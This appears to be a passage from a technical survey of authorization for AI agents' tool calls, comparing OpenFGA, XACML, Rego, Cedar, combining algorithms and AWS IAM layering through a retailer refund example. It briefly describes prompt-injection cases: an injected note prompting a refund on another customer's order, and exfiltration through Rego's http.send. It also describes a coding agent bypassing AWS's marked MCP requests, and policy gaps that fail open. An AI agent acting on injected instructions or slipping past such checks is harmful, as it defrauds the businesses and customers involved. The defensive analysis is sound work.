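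Zanzibar's published figures are from December 2018, so they are out of date. Pang and colleagues report more than two trillion tuples, over 10,000 servers and a peak of about 4.2 million checks per second. Over one week, checks that could use slightly old data had peak latencies of roughly 3 ms at the median, 11 ms at the 95th percentile and 93 ms at the 99.9th. Google measured these times on its own servers, so they exclude network time to and from the application. Checks that needed data less than ten seconds old were slower but about a hundred times rarer.

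The retailer's load would be tiny by comparison. An owner and a folder for each of 200,000 orders come to 400,000 tuples.

### Amounts and dates in a graph

Ownership fits this model well because it is a single link, `order:8841#owner@customer:204`. A $500 limit doesn't link two things, and storing a tuple for every acceptable amount would be impractical. A nightly job could enforce the 90-day limit by deleting old tuples, but old orders would remain refundable if the job failed.

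OpenFGA, an open-source engine based on Zanzibar's design, deals with such cases through conditions, which are short expressions attached to tuples. In the style of OpenFGA's *Authorization for MCP Servers*, the refund rule might look like this:

```
type customer

type order
  relations
    define can_refund: [customer with refund_terms]

condition refund_terms(amount: int, purchased: timestamp,
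    window: duration, current_time: timestamp) {
  amount <= 500 && current_time <= purchased + window
}
```

The tuple for order 8841 would name customer 204 and store the purchase date and a window of 2,160 hours, or 90 days. The request would supply the amount and the current time. This is in effect an attribute rule stored on a relationship. The time must again come from the enforcement point's clock, because an agent that could set it could make an expired permission valid again.

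### OpenFGA's model for tools

OpenFGA's guide, in its version of August 2026, applies the same machinery to tools on an MCP server. Users can belong to groups, and a role can go to single users or to a whole group. Each tool has a relation called `can_call`, which accepts four kinds of grant:

| Grant | Who may call the tool |
|---|---|
| `user:*` | Every logged-in user |
| `user` | One named user |
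| `role#assignee` | Everyone who holds a certain role, including through a group |
| Either of the last two, plus `temporal_grant` | The same people, until the grant runs out |

The condition `temporal_grant` holds while the current time is earlier than the start of the grant plus its duration.

The guide grants a harmless tool, `get_datetime`, to `user:*`, which means every user. Anne belongs to the managers group, which holds the admin role, and that role may call `greet`. To check whether Anne may call `greet`, the engine follows a path from her to the group, the role and the tool, so a role is one type of link among others. Carl belongs to no group, so he can call only `get_datetime`.

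Carl then gets `greet` for one hour from 10:00. The tuple stores the start time and the duration. A check at 10:30 returns `true` and one at 11:30 returns `false`, without anyone deleting the tuple.

This model controls who may call a tool but not which arguments they pass. If the retailer listed `process_refund` as a tool, everyone allowed to call it could use it on any order. OpenFGA shows two ways to be more precise, the first of which is to add another relation to the tool. Anne and her colleague Beth can both call `get_documents`, but only Anne's role has `can_view_private_documents`. The tool's own code has to check that relation and filter the results, so a bug there would expose the private documents.

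The other way is to treat each target of a tool as an object. In OpenFGA's *Modeling Task-Based Authorization for Agents*, one task may post to any Slack channel and another only to a single named channel. The enforcement point sends the engine the link between the channel and its tool with the request, so there is no need to store a tuple for every channel.

### The agent as a principal of its own

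In the tool model, the principal is the human user, but OpenFGA's *MCP Server Authorization* points out that the caller of an MCP server is always an agent. Every agent Anne runs therefore has access to all her tools, whether it manages her calendar or edits the company's documents. To give agents different permissions, the developer has to make each agent a principal.

OpenFGA's *Modeling Agents as Principals* adds agents to an issue tracker's permission model by allowing an agent in some of the places where the model already allowed a user. An agent called `triage-bot` that is made a member of one project can read the project and its issues but cannot edit or delete them. Assigning it to an issue lets it edit only that issue. Membership of the whole organization would let it read every project, so the guide recommends the narrower grants.

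Reusing relations designed for people saves work, but it gives an agent every permission attached to those relations. In the published model, an agent can be the reporter of an issue, and a reporter can delete the issue. An agent that files bug reports could therefore delete them. Permission to delete may be fine for a person who files a report by mistake, but a company that relies on the reports as a record would probably want a separate relation for agents.

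An agent's permanent permissions may be too broad for a particular task. OpenFGA's task model makes each task a principal that starts with no permissions. The application grants what the task needs, perhaps for ten minutes or two calls, and deletes the tuples when the task ends. If the grant limits the number of calls, the caller must keep count, because the engine only compares the number it receives with the limit. The model can also tie a task to one agent, so that the engine refuses a second agent presenting the same task number. This works only if the agent's identity, like a customer's, comes from a verified token.

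### What each model can express

| Model | Suits | Does not suit | Data to keep current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Which tools an agent may use | "Own orders", amounts, dates | Who holds each role, and what each role permits |
| Attribute | Amounts, dates, an owner recorded on the order | Chains of teams and folders | Facts about users and resources, and the clock |
| Relationship | Ownership, shared folders, delegation to agents | Amounts and dates, unless tuples carry conditions | A tuple for every link |

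None of the three approaches can check what free text means, for example whether the `body` of an email promises a customer something the retailer never offered.

Out-of-date records can block a legitimate call because an entry is missing, or leave access open because an obsolete entry remains. Hu and colleagues warn that users accumulate privileges if nobody removes obsolete entries from access lists. An agent that gains a permission for each new project and never loses one has the same problem.

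A relationship store adds another source of error because it often duplicates the application's own data. The retailer's order database already records who placed order 8841. If two customers merge their accounts and the application updates the database but not the tuples, the two systems will have conflicting records of who may have a refund. The enforcement point can avoid the second copy by sending the relevant relationships with each request, but then it has to collect them itself, as it would collect attributes for an attribute rule.

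Attributes are the best choice for the refund rule because the owner and date are already on the order and one predicate covers every customer. A relationship store is worth the extra upkeep when access depends on teams, shared folders and agents acting for particular employees.

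## Policy languages from XACML to Rego and Cedar

XACML, Rego and Cedar can all express the retailer's refund rule, and for an ordinary request they produce the same decision. They differ when a field is missing and when a rule has to do more than compare a few values. In the versions below, the enforcement point has already looked up order 8841 and added its owner and purchase date to the request.

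### XACML

OASIS, the consortium behind XACML, approved version 3.0 of the standard in 2013. An XACML rule is an XML document with a target, which selects the requests the rule applies to, and a condition, which tests them in detail. With the standard's long identifiers shortened and its type declarations left out, the refund rule looks like this:

```xml
<Rule RuleId="refund" Effect="Permit">
  <Target><AnyOf><AllOf>
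    <!-- consider this rule only for the refund tool -->
    <Match MatchId="string-equal">
      <AttributeValue>process_refund</AttributeValue>
      <AttributeDesignator Category="action" AttributeId="name"/>
    </Match>
  </AllOf></AnyOf></Target>
  <Condition><Apply FunctionId="and">
    <!-- the order belongs to the customer -->
    <Apply FunctionId="string-equal">
      <Apply FunctionId="string-one-and-only">
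        <AttributeDesignator Category="resource" AttributeId="owner"/>
      </Apply>
      <Apply FunctionId="string-one-and-only">
        <AttributeDesignator Category="subject" AttributeId="id"/>
      </Apply>
    </Apply>
    <!-- the amount is at most 500 -->
    <Apply FunctionId="integer-less-than-or-equal">
      <Apply FunctionId="integer-one-and-only">
        <AttributeDesignator Category="action" AttributeId="amount"/>
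      </Apply>
      <AttributeValue>500</AttributeValue>
    </Apply>
    <!-- the 90-day test has the same form: eleven more lines -->
  </Apply></Condition>
  <ObligationExpressions>
    <!-- a duty that comes with the permission -->
    <ObligationExpression ObligationId="email-receipt" FulfillOn="Permit"/>
  </ObligationExpressions>
</Rule>
```

XACML treats every attribute as a collection of values, so policies often use the function `one-and-only`, which returns the value if there is exactly one and raises an error otherwise. An order with two recorded owners therefore produces an error instead of a match.

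The engine checks the target first and evaluates the condition only if the target matches. There are four possible results:

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| $120 on the customer's own recent order | Permit |
| Any refund that a separate rule with the effect Deny matches, such as one for frozen accounts | Deny |
| $600 on the same order, or a call to another tool | NotApplicable |
| A refund for which the order database failed to supply an owner | Indeterminate |

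The $600 refund doesn't result in Deny, because a permit rule has no effect when its condition is false. Unless the policy's combining algorithm turns the result into Deny, whether the refund goes ahead depends on the enforcement point. The standard describes a deny-biased enforcement point, which allows a call only on Permit, and a permit-biased one, which blocks a call only on Deny. An agent's gateway should be deny-biased, because a permit-biased one would let the $600 refund through.

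The last part of the rule is an obligation, an instruction that the engine returns with its decision. This one requires the enforcement point to email a receipt. If the enforcement point doesn't recognize the instruction or can't carry it out, it must refuse the refund even though the decision was Permit. Obligations suit agents because permission often comes with a duty, such as removing card numbers from a tool's output before the model reads it.

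The drawback is poor readability, since this one rule runs to more than 40 lines with the date test. Cutler and colleagues mention ALFA, a more readable notation for the same language. They also looked for a tool to check XACML policies against a schema of the application's data, but found none.

### Rego

Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent (OPA), a general-purpose policy engine. Rego descends from Datalog, a database query language in which a program consists of facts and if-then rules. In Rego, the facts are JSON documents.

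```rego
package refunds

default allow := false    # default deny, added by the author

allow if {
    input.action.name == "process_refund"
    input.resource.properties.owner == input.subject.id
    input.action.properties.amount <= 500

    # times in nanoseconds
    now := time.parse_rfc3339_ns(input.context.time)
    bought := time.parse_rfc3339_ns(input.resource.properties.purchased)
    now - bought <= 90 * 24 * 3600 * 1000000000
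}
```

The enforcement point sends the request as `input` and queries the value of `data.refunds.allow`. OPA sets `allow` to true if every line in the braces holds. If there were a second `allow` rule, the refund would need to satisfy only one of them. When a line contains a variable with several possible values, such as one of the user's teams, OPA searches for a value that makes the remaining lines true.

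Rules can also read stored JSON under `data`. *Beyond Policy Engines* (2026) lists bundles among OPA's operational features. These are packages of policies and data that OPA loads. A bundle works for a list of staff roles, but if there are 200,000 orders that change all day, it is better for the enforcement point to send the order data with the request.

Rego gives the word `allow` no special meaning. Cutler and colleagues criticize this because each policy author has to invent a way to represent permission and refusal, and later readers have to work out that representation. The same freedom lets a rule return any JSON value. The retailer's rule could return a decision with a reason and a duty to email a receipt, which would reproduce XACML's obligations through a convention used only by the retailer's policy and enforcement point.

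In Rego, a reference to a missing field is undefined rather than an error, and a line with an undefined value does not hold. If the request has no amount, the refund rule fails and the default gives `false`, as the retailer wants. Under default settings, a malformed date has the same effect.

In Rego, a wrong field name after `not` can allow an action the policy was meant to block. Suppose the retailer adds the line `not input.resource.properties.fraud_hold` to stop refunds on suspicious orders, but the field in the order database is named `fraudHold`. The reference is undefined, `not` turns undefined into true, and the agent can refund every order with a fraud hold. A test on an order without a hold would still pass, so the mistake could go unnoticed. Rego can check field names against a JSON schema if the policy author supplies one, although Cutler and colleagues note that nobody has proved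 this check sound.

Rego's built-in functions can also reach outside the policy. `time.now_ns` reads the clock, and `http.send` makes a web request, so the refund rule could ask a fraud service about the customer during evaluation. The decision then depends on a server that may be slow or down, and the same request may get a different answer tomorrow. The risk is greater if the rule builds the web address from one of the tool's arguments. The model writes those arguments, so an attacker who injects an instruction could use the permission check to send data to another server before the call is approved. OPA lets operators disable individual functions, and `http.send` is a good candidate for agent policies.

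### Cedar

Cedar's version of the rule is the shortest. AWS designed the language for authorization alone, so permission and refusal are part of its grammar.

```cedar
permit (
  principal,                             // scope
  action == Action::"process_refund",
  resource
)
when {                                   // conditions
  resource.owner == principal &&
  context.amount <= 500 &&
  context.now <= resource.purchased.offset(duration("90d"))
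};
```

A policy begins with `permit` or `forbid`. The scope in parentheses can limit it to a particular principal, action or resource, or a group of them, and the conditions add further tests. This version needs the order as its resource, so it would have to be changed to run in AgentCore, where the resource is the gateway.

For a request σ and a set of policies C, Cutler and colleagues define the decision in two steps. Let S be the policies in C that evaluate to true for σ. Then

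allow(σ) ⇔ S contains at least one permit and no forbid.

The order of the policies makes no difference. Default deny also follows directly, because an empty S contains no permit.

Evaluating thousands of policies for every request would be slow, so Cedar can index policies by the principal and resource named in their scopes, using a special entry, Any, where a scope names no principal or no resource. If customer 204 belongs to the group `gold` and order 8841 lies in the folder `disputes`, the relevant principals are 204, `gold` and Any, and the relevant resources are 8841, `disputes` and Any. The engine looks up all nine principal-resource pairs, however many policies the store holds. The refund rule names no principal or resource, so it is stored under Any for both, and the engine evaluates it for every request.

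Authors can check a policy before using it by declaring the application's data in a schema:

```cedarschema
entity Customer;
entity Order { owner: Customer, purchased: datetime };

action process_refund appliesTo {
  principal: [Customer], resource: [Order],
  context: { amount: Long, now: datetime }
};
```

For each action, the validator checks the types in the policy against every combination of principal and resource types that the action accepts. For `process_refund`, the resource is an `Order`, whose owner is a `Customer`, so the first condition passes the type check. For `get_order`, the test on the action is always false, so the validator skips the rest of the rule. Without this step, it would report an error whenever a rule mentioned a field that some unrelated resource lacks. It also warns about policies that can never be true.

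This catches the misspelled tool names that caused trouble at the gateway. AgentCore generates its schema from the MCP tool descriptions, so a `forbid` rule for a tool that doesn't exist fails validation before anyone deploys it. Validation doesn't check whether the rule is a good one. For example, all three versions of the refund rule allow a refund of minus $50.

### When a Cedar rule raises an error

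In Cedar, reading a missing attribute is an error. Since only policies that evaluate to true count, the policy with the error drops out of the decision. For a `permit` this is safe, because one fewer permission can only lead to a refusal. A `forbid` is another matter:

```cedar
forbid (principal, action == Action::"process_refund", resource)
when { resource.fraudHold };
```

If the order record arrives without `fraudHold`, evaluating this policy causes an error and the policy has no effect. The refund rule still permits the call, so the overall evaluation succeeds and the enforcement point receives Allow instead of a failure. A Rego deny rule that refers to an undefined field also fails open, whereas XACML can return the error as an Indeterminate result.

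The validator helps if the schema marks the field as optional. It then rejects the policy until the author first tests whether the field exists. But the obvious repair, `when { resource has fraudHold && resource.fraudHold }`, passes validation and still does nothing when the field is missing. The author has to turn the rule around:

```cedar
forbid (principal, action == Action::"process_refund", resource)
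unless { resource has fraudHold && !resource.fraudHold };
```

This blocks the refund unless the record shows that there is no hold.

If the schema marks the field as required, the first version passes validation. Cutler and colleagues proved that validated policies don't hit such errors, but the proof assumes that the records match the schema and that every record a policy refers to is present. The enforcement point should therefore check the records it sends. It can also read the diagnostics returned with each decision, which list any policy that raised an error, and refuse the call if a `forbid` is among them. Both checks are worth having for a tool that pays out money.

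### What each language gives up

Suppose the retailer changes the refund tool so that the agent can refund several items at once, with a separate amount for each. The $500 limit now applies to the total. In Rego this takes one extra expression:

```rego
allow if {
    input.action.name == "refund_items"
    amounts := [item.amount |              # collect every amount
        some item in input.action.properties.items]
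    sum(amounts) <= 500
}
```

(The ownership and date tests are left out.) Cedar can't express this rule. It can test whether a set contains a value, but it has no loops and no way to add up a list of unknown length.

The retailer could have the enforcement point calculate the total and send it as `context.total`, which Cedar can compare with 500. This works, but part of the rule is then in ordinary code, where an auditor reading the policy will not see it. The Rego expression skips any item that has no `amount` without raising an error, so the agent could exceed the limit if the tool treats a missing amount as a full refund of that item.

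| | XACML | Rego | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the answer | Four results, with obligations | Any JSON value | Allow or deny, with diagnostics |
| Effect of a missing field | Indeterminate | The line does not hold | The policy drops out |
| Web requests from within a rule | No | Yes | No |
| Typical evaluation time | Polynomial | Polynomial | Linear |
| Worst case | Polynomial | Exponential | Quadratic |
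| Automatic analysis | Limited subsets | No general method | Every validated policy |

The running times come from Cutler and colleagues' comparison and describe how time grows with the size of the policy and its input. Exponential time is rare in practice, but they warn that small changes to a Rego policy can have a surprisingly large effect on speed.

Cedar's restrictions matter most for the last row. Because a Cedar policy has no loops, state or outside calls, a tool can translate it into a logical formula and determine whether two versions permit the same requests. No tool can do this for every pair of Rego policies, because Rego has negation and statements about every element of a collection, which make equivalence undecidable even without recursion. Cutler and colleagues argue that the analysis would be difficult for Rego because Datalog equivalence is undecidable, but that classical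 result concerns recursive programs, and OPA rejects recursive rules. A particular Rego rule may still be easy to analyze, as the refund rule would be.

Cedar's design proved too limited for AWS customers who wanted rules about sequences of tool calls. In 2026 AWS released Dogwood, a language that builds on Cedar by adding conditions on an agent's history. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that AWS created a separate language instead of extending Cedar itself because these conditions don't work with Cedar's analysis tools.

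Most rules for tool calls compare an argument with a limit or with a field in a record. Cedar can express these rules, and its validator prevents a kind of mistake that Rego allows. Rego is the better choice when policies have to inspect nested lists of arguments, or when a company already uses OPA elsewhere and has people who can read Rego.

### How fast the engines are

The most detailed speed comparison comes from Cedar's designers, most of whom work at AWS. Cutler and colleagues wrote the same permissions in Cedar, Rego and OpenFGA's language for three applications: a file store modeled on Google Drive, a code host modeled on GitHub, and a small to-do list app. The first two are OpenFGA's own examples. For each size of application, they generated 200 random datasets with 500 requests each and checked that all three engines gave the same answers. They timed only the decision, with everything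 already in memory, so the results exclude network traffic and policy loading.

For the file store, a decision took this long, in microseconds:

| Engine | Median, 5 of each entity | 99th percentile | Median, 50 of each entity | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | 4 | under 10 | 5 | under 10 |
| OpenFGA | 89 | 283 | 219 | 3,012 |
| Rego | 76 | 391 | 676 | 1,933 |

The entities are users, groups, documents and folders. By median time, averaged over all sizes, Cedar was 29 to 35 times faster than OpenFGA, depending on the application, and 43 to 81 times faster than Rego.

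The choice of workload favors Cedar over Rego. All three applications depend on groups within groups, which Cedar and OpenFGA handle natively, whereas a Rego policy has to run a graph search for each request. Cutler and colleagues acknowledge that Rego scales much better if the application works out the nested memberships beforehand. OpenFGA was at a disadvantage for a different reason. Its developers told them that its in-memory store is mainly for debugging and not optimized. The gap between Cedar and Rego would probably be smaller for the refund rule, which involves no groups. The tests also used old software, including Cedar 3.0.1, while *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) used version 4.13.0.

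In the paper's tests, indexing made decisions 10 to 18 times faster, but only compared with a version that stored a separate policy for each grant and had no index. Compared with the ordinary Cedar version, which keeps the grants in the data, the indexed version was 18% faster for the code host but 94% slower for the file store. Anyone who stores thousands of policies still needs an index. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) timed an engine that reads its policies one after another, with the matching policy last. The median time rose from 0.06 ms with 10 policies to 3.1 ms with 1,000 and 17.2 ms with 5,000.

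More recent measurements give a different ranking. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026), which tests its own governance engine against OPA and Cedar, reports a mean of 1.89 ms for OPA and 8.56 ms for Cedar. The paper points out that the two ran in different setups, so this is not a controlled comparison. A Cedar decision of 8.56 ms is about 1,700 times the median in AWS's file-store test, and almost all of the difference must come from the software around the engine. (Both engines gave the right answer in 80% of 150 cases. They had equivalent policies, so the tie is no surprise.)

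*Before the Tool Call* (2026) shows how much the software around a policy engine can affect speed. The median permission check took 53 ms as a cloud service, excluding the client's network delay, and 174 ms on the local machine. The local check was slower because it started a separate Python process for each call. A team that wants faster checks should look at how it calls the engine before considering a change of language.

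For a single agent, the speed difference between engines hardly matters. In the *VeriWeave Govern* test, a cloud language model took 1.34 seconds per case, so model responses for a task with 20 tool calls would take about 27 seconds at that rate. Rego's slowest median in the file-store test would add 14 ms to the whole task, and Cedar's would add 0.1 ms. The difference becomes noticeable when a gateway filters a long list of tools. At the same medians, checking each of Toolathlon's 604 tools once would take 0.4 seconds with Rego and 3 ms with Cedar.

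### Where the languages stand at the end of 2026

Cedar and OPA both belong to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), a neutral home for open-source infrastructure software. OPA reached the foundation's highest stage, graduated, in 2021. Its creators left Styra, the company they had founded around it, for Apple in 2025, but the project stayed with the foundation. AWS's *Cedar Joins CNCF as a Sandbox Project* announced that Cedar had entered at the earliest stage, and InfoQ dates the entry to late 2025. A company worried about depending on one vendor has more reason for caution with Cedar, although both are open source.

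Cedar has stronger backing than Rego for use with agents. AWS released Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore in thirteen regions on March 3, according to its announcement, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). AWS began a preview of Greenlight in December 2026. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026), Greenlight drafts policies with a language model, checks them by automated reasoning and can deploy them to the same gateway. OPA has no comparable service of its own for agents, but Microsoft's toolkit accepts Rego alongside Cedar, and any gateway can query an OPA server over HTTP.

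AWS announced another policy language at its re:Invent conference in December 2026. AWS vice president Andy Warfield described data permissions called grants, which are still in development. AWS plans to publish the language as an open-source reference early in 2027 and then introduce it gradually into its services. These details come from an automatically generated MarketBeat report, so they warrant some caution. How grants will relate to Cedar is unclear. If they control access to the data itself, they could enforce the ownership condition that AgentCore's sample refund rule leaves out.

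## Combining the rules of users, operators, organizations and tool providers

Until now the retailer has written every rule, but several parties can set rules for a single refund. Suppose a payment company (the tool provider) runs the server that offers `process_refund` and caps refunds at $1,000. The retailer (the organization) caps them at $500 and forbids them more than 90 days after purchase. Its support department (the operator) runs the agent and permits support agents to issue refunds. Customer 204 (the user) has told the agent not to send anything by email.

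Authorization systems had to combine rules from different parties before AI agents existed. OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft successor to XACML that no longer depends on XML, gives the example of personal data. The owner of the data sets some disclosure rules, the company holding it sets others, and the engine has to produce one decision from both.

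### Who may loosen a limit

| Party | Its rule in the example | What it may permit | What it may forbid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool provider | No refund above $1,000 | Use of its own service | Any use of its service |
| Organization | No refund above $500 or after 90 days | Use of its money and records | Anything its agents do |
| Operator | Support agents may issue refunds | Whatever the organization leaves open | Anything its own agent does |
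| User | No email | Use of the user's own data | Anything the agent does for that user |

Only the party that set a limit, or someone it has named, should be able to loosen it. The support department may lower the cap to $200 for a new agent but may not raise it to $600. The retailer may name a supervisor who can approve a $600 refund. The customer can withdraw the ban on email at any time but cannot change the 90 days.

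A system can let any party with a stake in a tool call add restrictions, because a mistaken or forged restriction usually does nothing worse than make the task fail.

### Three ways to settle a disagreement

A combining algorithm turns the results of several rules into one decision. Three are in common use:

- Under deny-overrides, one deny outweighs any number of allows.
- Under permit-overrides, one allow outweighs any number of denies.
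- Under first-applicable, the engine goes through the rules in order and returns the result of the first one that applies.

OASIS defines all three for XACML 3.0, including what happens when a rule doesn't apply or can't be evaluated:

| Results of the rules | Deny-overrides | Permit-overrides | First-applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| An allow and a deny | Deny | Allow | Whichever comes first |
| An allow; the rest not applicable | Allow | Allow | Allow |
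| All not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| An allow, and a deny rule with an error | Error | Allow | Allow or error, whichever comes first |
| A deny, and an allow rule with an error | Deny | Error | Deny or error, whichever comes first |

The four parties' rules could form this list:

```
provider       deny    refunds above $1,000
organization   deny    refunds above $500
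organization   deny    refunds after 90 days
operator       allow   refunds by support agents
user           deny    email
```

Customer 204 now asks for a $700 refund on an order placed 30 days ago. The organization's cap forbids the refund, but the operator's permission allows it. Deny-overrides refuses the refund. Permit-overrides allows it, but would also allow a $5,000 refund on a two-year-old order, so no limit in the list has any effect. First-applicable refuses it because the cap comes before the permission, but would allow it if someone moved the permission to the top.

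A $120 refund on the same order should be uncontroversial, but the result depends on the combining algorithm if the order database fails to supply the purchase date and the 90-day rule produces an error. Deny-overrides also returns an error, because the failed rule might have been a deny, and a deny-biased enforcement point then blocks the call. Permit-overrides allows the refund. First-applicable allows it if the operator's rule comes before the 90-day rule, because the engine then never checks the date. Otherwise, it stops with an error at the 90-day rule.

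The customer's ban on email blocks a later call to `send_email`, but it doesn't apply to `process_refund`, so it affects none of these results. However, the XACML version of the refund rule in the previous section came with an obligation to email a receipt. The enforcement point sends that receipt without a tool call that the customer's rule could match. If it follows the ban instead, it has to refuse the refund, because it can't carry out the obligation. The retailer should require a receipt without specifying the channel.

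Deny-overrides is the best choice for combining different parties' rules, since it is the only one of the three algorithms that enforces everyone's limits regardless of rule order. First-applicable is convenient within one party's list, where a single author controls the order and can put exceptions above general rules. XACML lets policies contain other policies with different algorithms, so the retailer can use both.

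Cedar always applies deny-overrides, a property that Cutler and colleagues proved with a proof assistant. Other products make this configurable. NVIDIA's *How authorization requests are evaluated* describes a permission service in which a configured priority determines whether a forbid takes precedence. Anyone who audits such a system has to read the configuration as well as the rules.

### Gaps and conflicts

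Deny-overrides protects a limit only if the rule's author wrote it as a prohibition. Suppose the payment company's rule permits refunds up to $1,000 and the retailer's permits refunds up to $500. A $700 refund goes through because the payment company's rule permits it and the retailer's rule doesn't apply, so nothing denies it. AWS's sample gateway rule also uses a permit, for amounts below $500, so adding a second permit with a higher limit would raise the cap.

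Set notation makes the problem easier to see. In 2002 Bonatti, De Capitani di Vimercati and Samarati proposed an algebra that treats a policy as a set of permitted actions and combines policies by operations such as union, intersection and subtraction. Let Aᵢ be the calls that party i permits and Fᵢ those it forbids. Deny-overrides with default deny permits

(A₁ ∪ … ∪ Aₙ) \ (F₁ ∪ … ∪ Fₙ).

A stricter combination requires every party's permission:

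(A₁ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ) \ (F₁ ∪ … ∪ Fₙ).

The union ignores a party that has no matching rule, while the intersection counts the missing rule as a refusal. Under intersection, the $700 refund therefore fails even though both caps are permissions. The drawback is that every other refund fails too, because the customer's only rule is a ban on email, which permits nothing. Each party therefore needs a broad starting permission that it can then narrow.

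Bruns and Huth later used a logic with four values, which separates two situations that a plain yes or no hides. For each call, they ask whether the policy contains grounds to permit it and whether it contains grounds to forbid it:

| Grounds to permit | Grounds to forbid | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Grant |
| No | Yes | Deny |
| No | No | Gap |
| Yes | Yes | Conflict |

One way to combine two policies is to pool their grounds for granting or denying an action. If one policy grants the action and the other denies it, the result is a conflict. If one policy has a gap, meaning it neither grants nor denies the action, the result is whatever the other policy returns. A separate step then turns conflicts and gaps into decisions. Deny-overrides turns a conflict into a denial, and default deny does the same for a gap.

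The retailer would block both kinds of call, but it needs to follow them up differently. The $700 refund is a conflict, which a supervisor could settle. A call to a new tool that no party has mentioned is a gap, and someone has to write a rule for it. XACML represents the gap as NotApplicable but has no general value for conflict, because deny-overrides returns Deny as soon as it finds one. A log that keeps only the final answer won't tell the support department that its permission and the retailer's cap disagree. (Tools can also search for such conflicts before anyone deploys the rules.)

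The combining algorithms need exact definitions because their names are ambiguous. For example, under deny-overrides in older versions of XACML, an error in a policy produced Deny, but an error in a deny rule inside a policy produced Indeterminate. Ramli, Nielson and Nielson gave XACML 3.0 a formal semantics because descriptions in English are easy to misinterpret.

### An agent gets at most what both hold

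Intersection has a second use, which is to limit an agent that acts for someone else:

allow(agent for user, call) = allow(agent, call) ∧ allow(user, call).

Combining the rules of several parties addresses the confused deputy problem, which Norm Hardy described in 1988. A compiler on a time-sharing system had permission to write to a system directory that held its usage statistics and the billing records. A user who had no right to touch the billing file named it as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it. The operating system had checked the compiler's rights but not the user's.

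The support agent serves every customer, so its own rights cover every order. While helping customer 204, it reads an injected note containing an instruction to refund order 9015, which belongs to customer 377. A check of the agent's rights alone would allow the refund, but a check of customer 204's rights blocks it.

Customer 204 has no permission to run `process_refund`, because only the retailer's staff and agents do. If the formula required the customer to have that permission, the engine would deny every refund. The engine has to use the ownership condition to check whether the customer is entitled to a refund on this order. When the agent works for an employee who could do the job by hand, the employee's ordinary permissions are enough.

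A chain of agents needs the same test at each link. XACML and its successor have a separate category for intermediaries, the parties that pass a request on, so a rule can depend on both the user who started the request and the agents that relayed it.

Intersecting permissions does not stop an agent from misusing rights that the user also has. In the theft from the first section, both the user and the agent were allowed to read the inbox and send email to anyone, so the intersection also allowed forwarding the inbox to a stranger.

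It can also be unclear whose rights an agent should use when it has several users. Suppose Alice and Bob share an agent in a chat channel, and only Alice may read the payroll. If the agent uses the rights of whoever asks, Bob will see the salaries when Alice asks about them. If it uses only the rights that everyone in the channel holds, adding an intern can make the agent nearly useless. The second option is safer for answers that everyone can read, and Alice can ask about salaries privately. Even then, the agent mustn't use what it learned in that private conversation when it talks to Bob, so it needs separate memories as well as checks on tool calls.

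A background job may have no user. If a nightly report runs with the rights of the employee who scheduled it, it may keep those rights after she leaves that position. It is better to give the job its own identity, with permission only to read a few sources and write one file. The job can still be a confused deputy if some of the report's readers aren't allowed to see those sources, so its owner has to limit its access to data that every reader is allowed to see.

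### How AWS combines its layers

AWS's permission system has combined rules from several parties since long before agents. AWS (2025) describes these steps for a request within one account:

1. The engine searches every applicable policy for an explicit deny. One is enough to refuse the request.
2. The organization's policies must allow the request. One kind limits what the account's principals can do, and another limits what anyone can do with its resources.
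3. A policy on the user or role, or one on the resource itself, must permit it.
4. If the user or role has a permissions boundary, which caps what it can ever be granted, the boundary must allow the request.
5. If the temporary credentials came with a session policy, that must allow it too.

Let D mean that an explicit deny applies, and let O, I, R, B and S mean that the organization, identity, resource, boundary and session policies allow the request. Then, for most requests,

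allow = ¬D ∧ O ∧ (I ∨ R) ∧ B ∧ S.

AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* calls the combination of identity-based policies (I) and resource-based policies (R) a union, and it calls their combinations with boundaries and organization policies intersections. A missing boundary or session policy counts as true, so it doesn't restrict access. Under intersection, a policy that doesn't mention an action blocks it. To avoid this, when an organization turns on resource control policies, AWS attaches one that allows everything and that administrators can't detach. Administrators restrict access by adding denies.

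The session policy is useful for agents because a harness can request credentials that cover only the current task. But if a resource's own policy grants access directly to the session, that grant can take effect even without an allow in I, B and S. For example, an agent whose session policy allows only reading could delete files from a storage bucket if the bucket's policy grants deletion to its session. An explicit deny would still block the deletion, so administrators should write any limit that must always hold as a deny.

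In *Understanding IAM for Managed AWS MCP Servers*, AWS applies this system to agents. A developer's agent calls an MCP server that AWS runs, and the server marks the request as having come through it and forwards it to the service behind it. That service checks the developer's existing permissions, so the agent can do no more than the developer can. An organization can restrict the agent further with a deny rule that applies only to marked requests, for example to stop agents deleting stored files while developers can still delete them by hand.

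A coding agent with a terminal and the developer's credentials could bypass AWS's managed servers and send an unmarked request that would look like the developer's own. Deny rules can also stop working without anyone editing them. Some organizations blocked the MCP server by denying actions such as `aws-mcp:InvokeMcp`, but AWS later retired those actions, and the old rules no longer have any effect, according to its troubleshooting guide.

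### Agentao's fixed order

Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe a harness for agents that run on a user's own machine. Its permission check can allow a call, deny it or ask for confirmation, and always follows the same order:

1. Deny anything that fails a built-in safety check.
2. In read-only mode, deny any tool without a read-only label.
3. Deny anything that matches a restriction set for this run.
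4. Go through the rules of the user and the host application, and return the result of the first match.
5. Do the same with the rules of the current mode, such as planning.
6. If nothing has matched, ask for confirmation if the tool requires it. Otherwise allow the call.

The first three steps can only deny, so no later permission can override them. The customer's ban on email belongs in step 3. The retailer's $500 cap should go there too, because in step 4 it would work only if it came before the operator's permission to refund.

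The order has two weak points. Planning mode is supposed to prevent changes to files, but its rules come after the host's, so a general host permission to write files would override them. The last step also allows a registered tool that no rule mentions, unless the tool requires confirmation. This is default allow, although Jin and colleagues call the procedure conservative and say that ambiguous cases fail closed. A deployment can fix this second problem by ending the list with a rule that denies everything else. The paper has no quantitative evaluation, so it is unknown how often either problem would arise.

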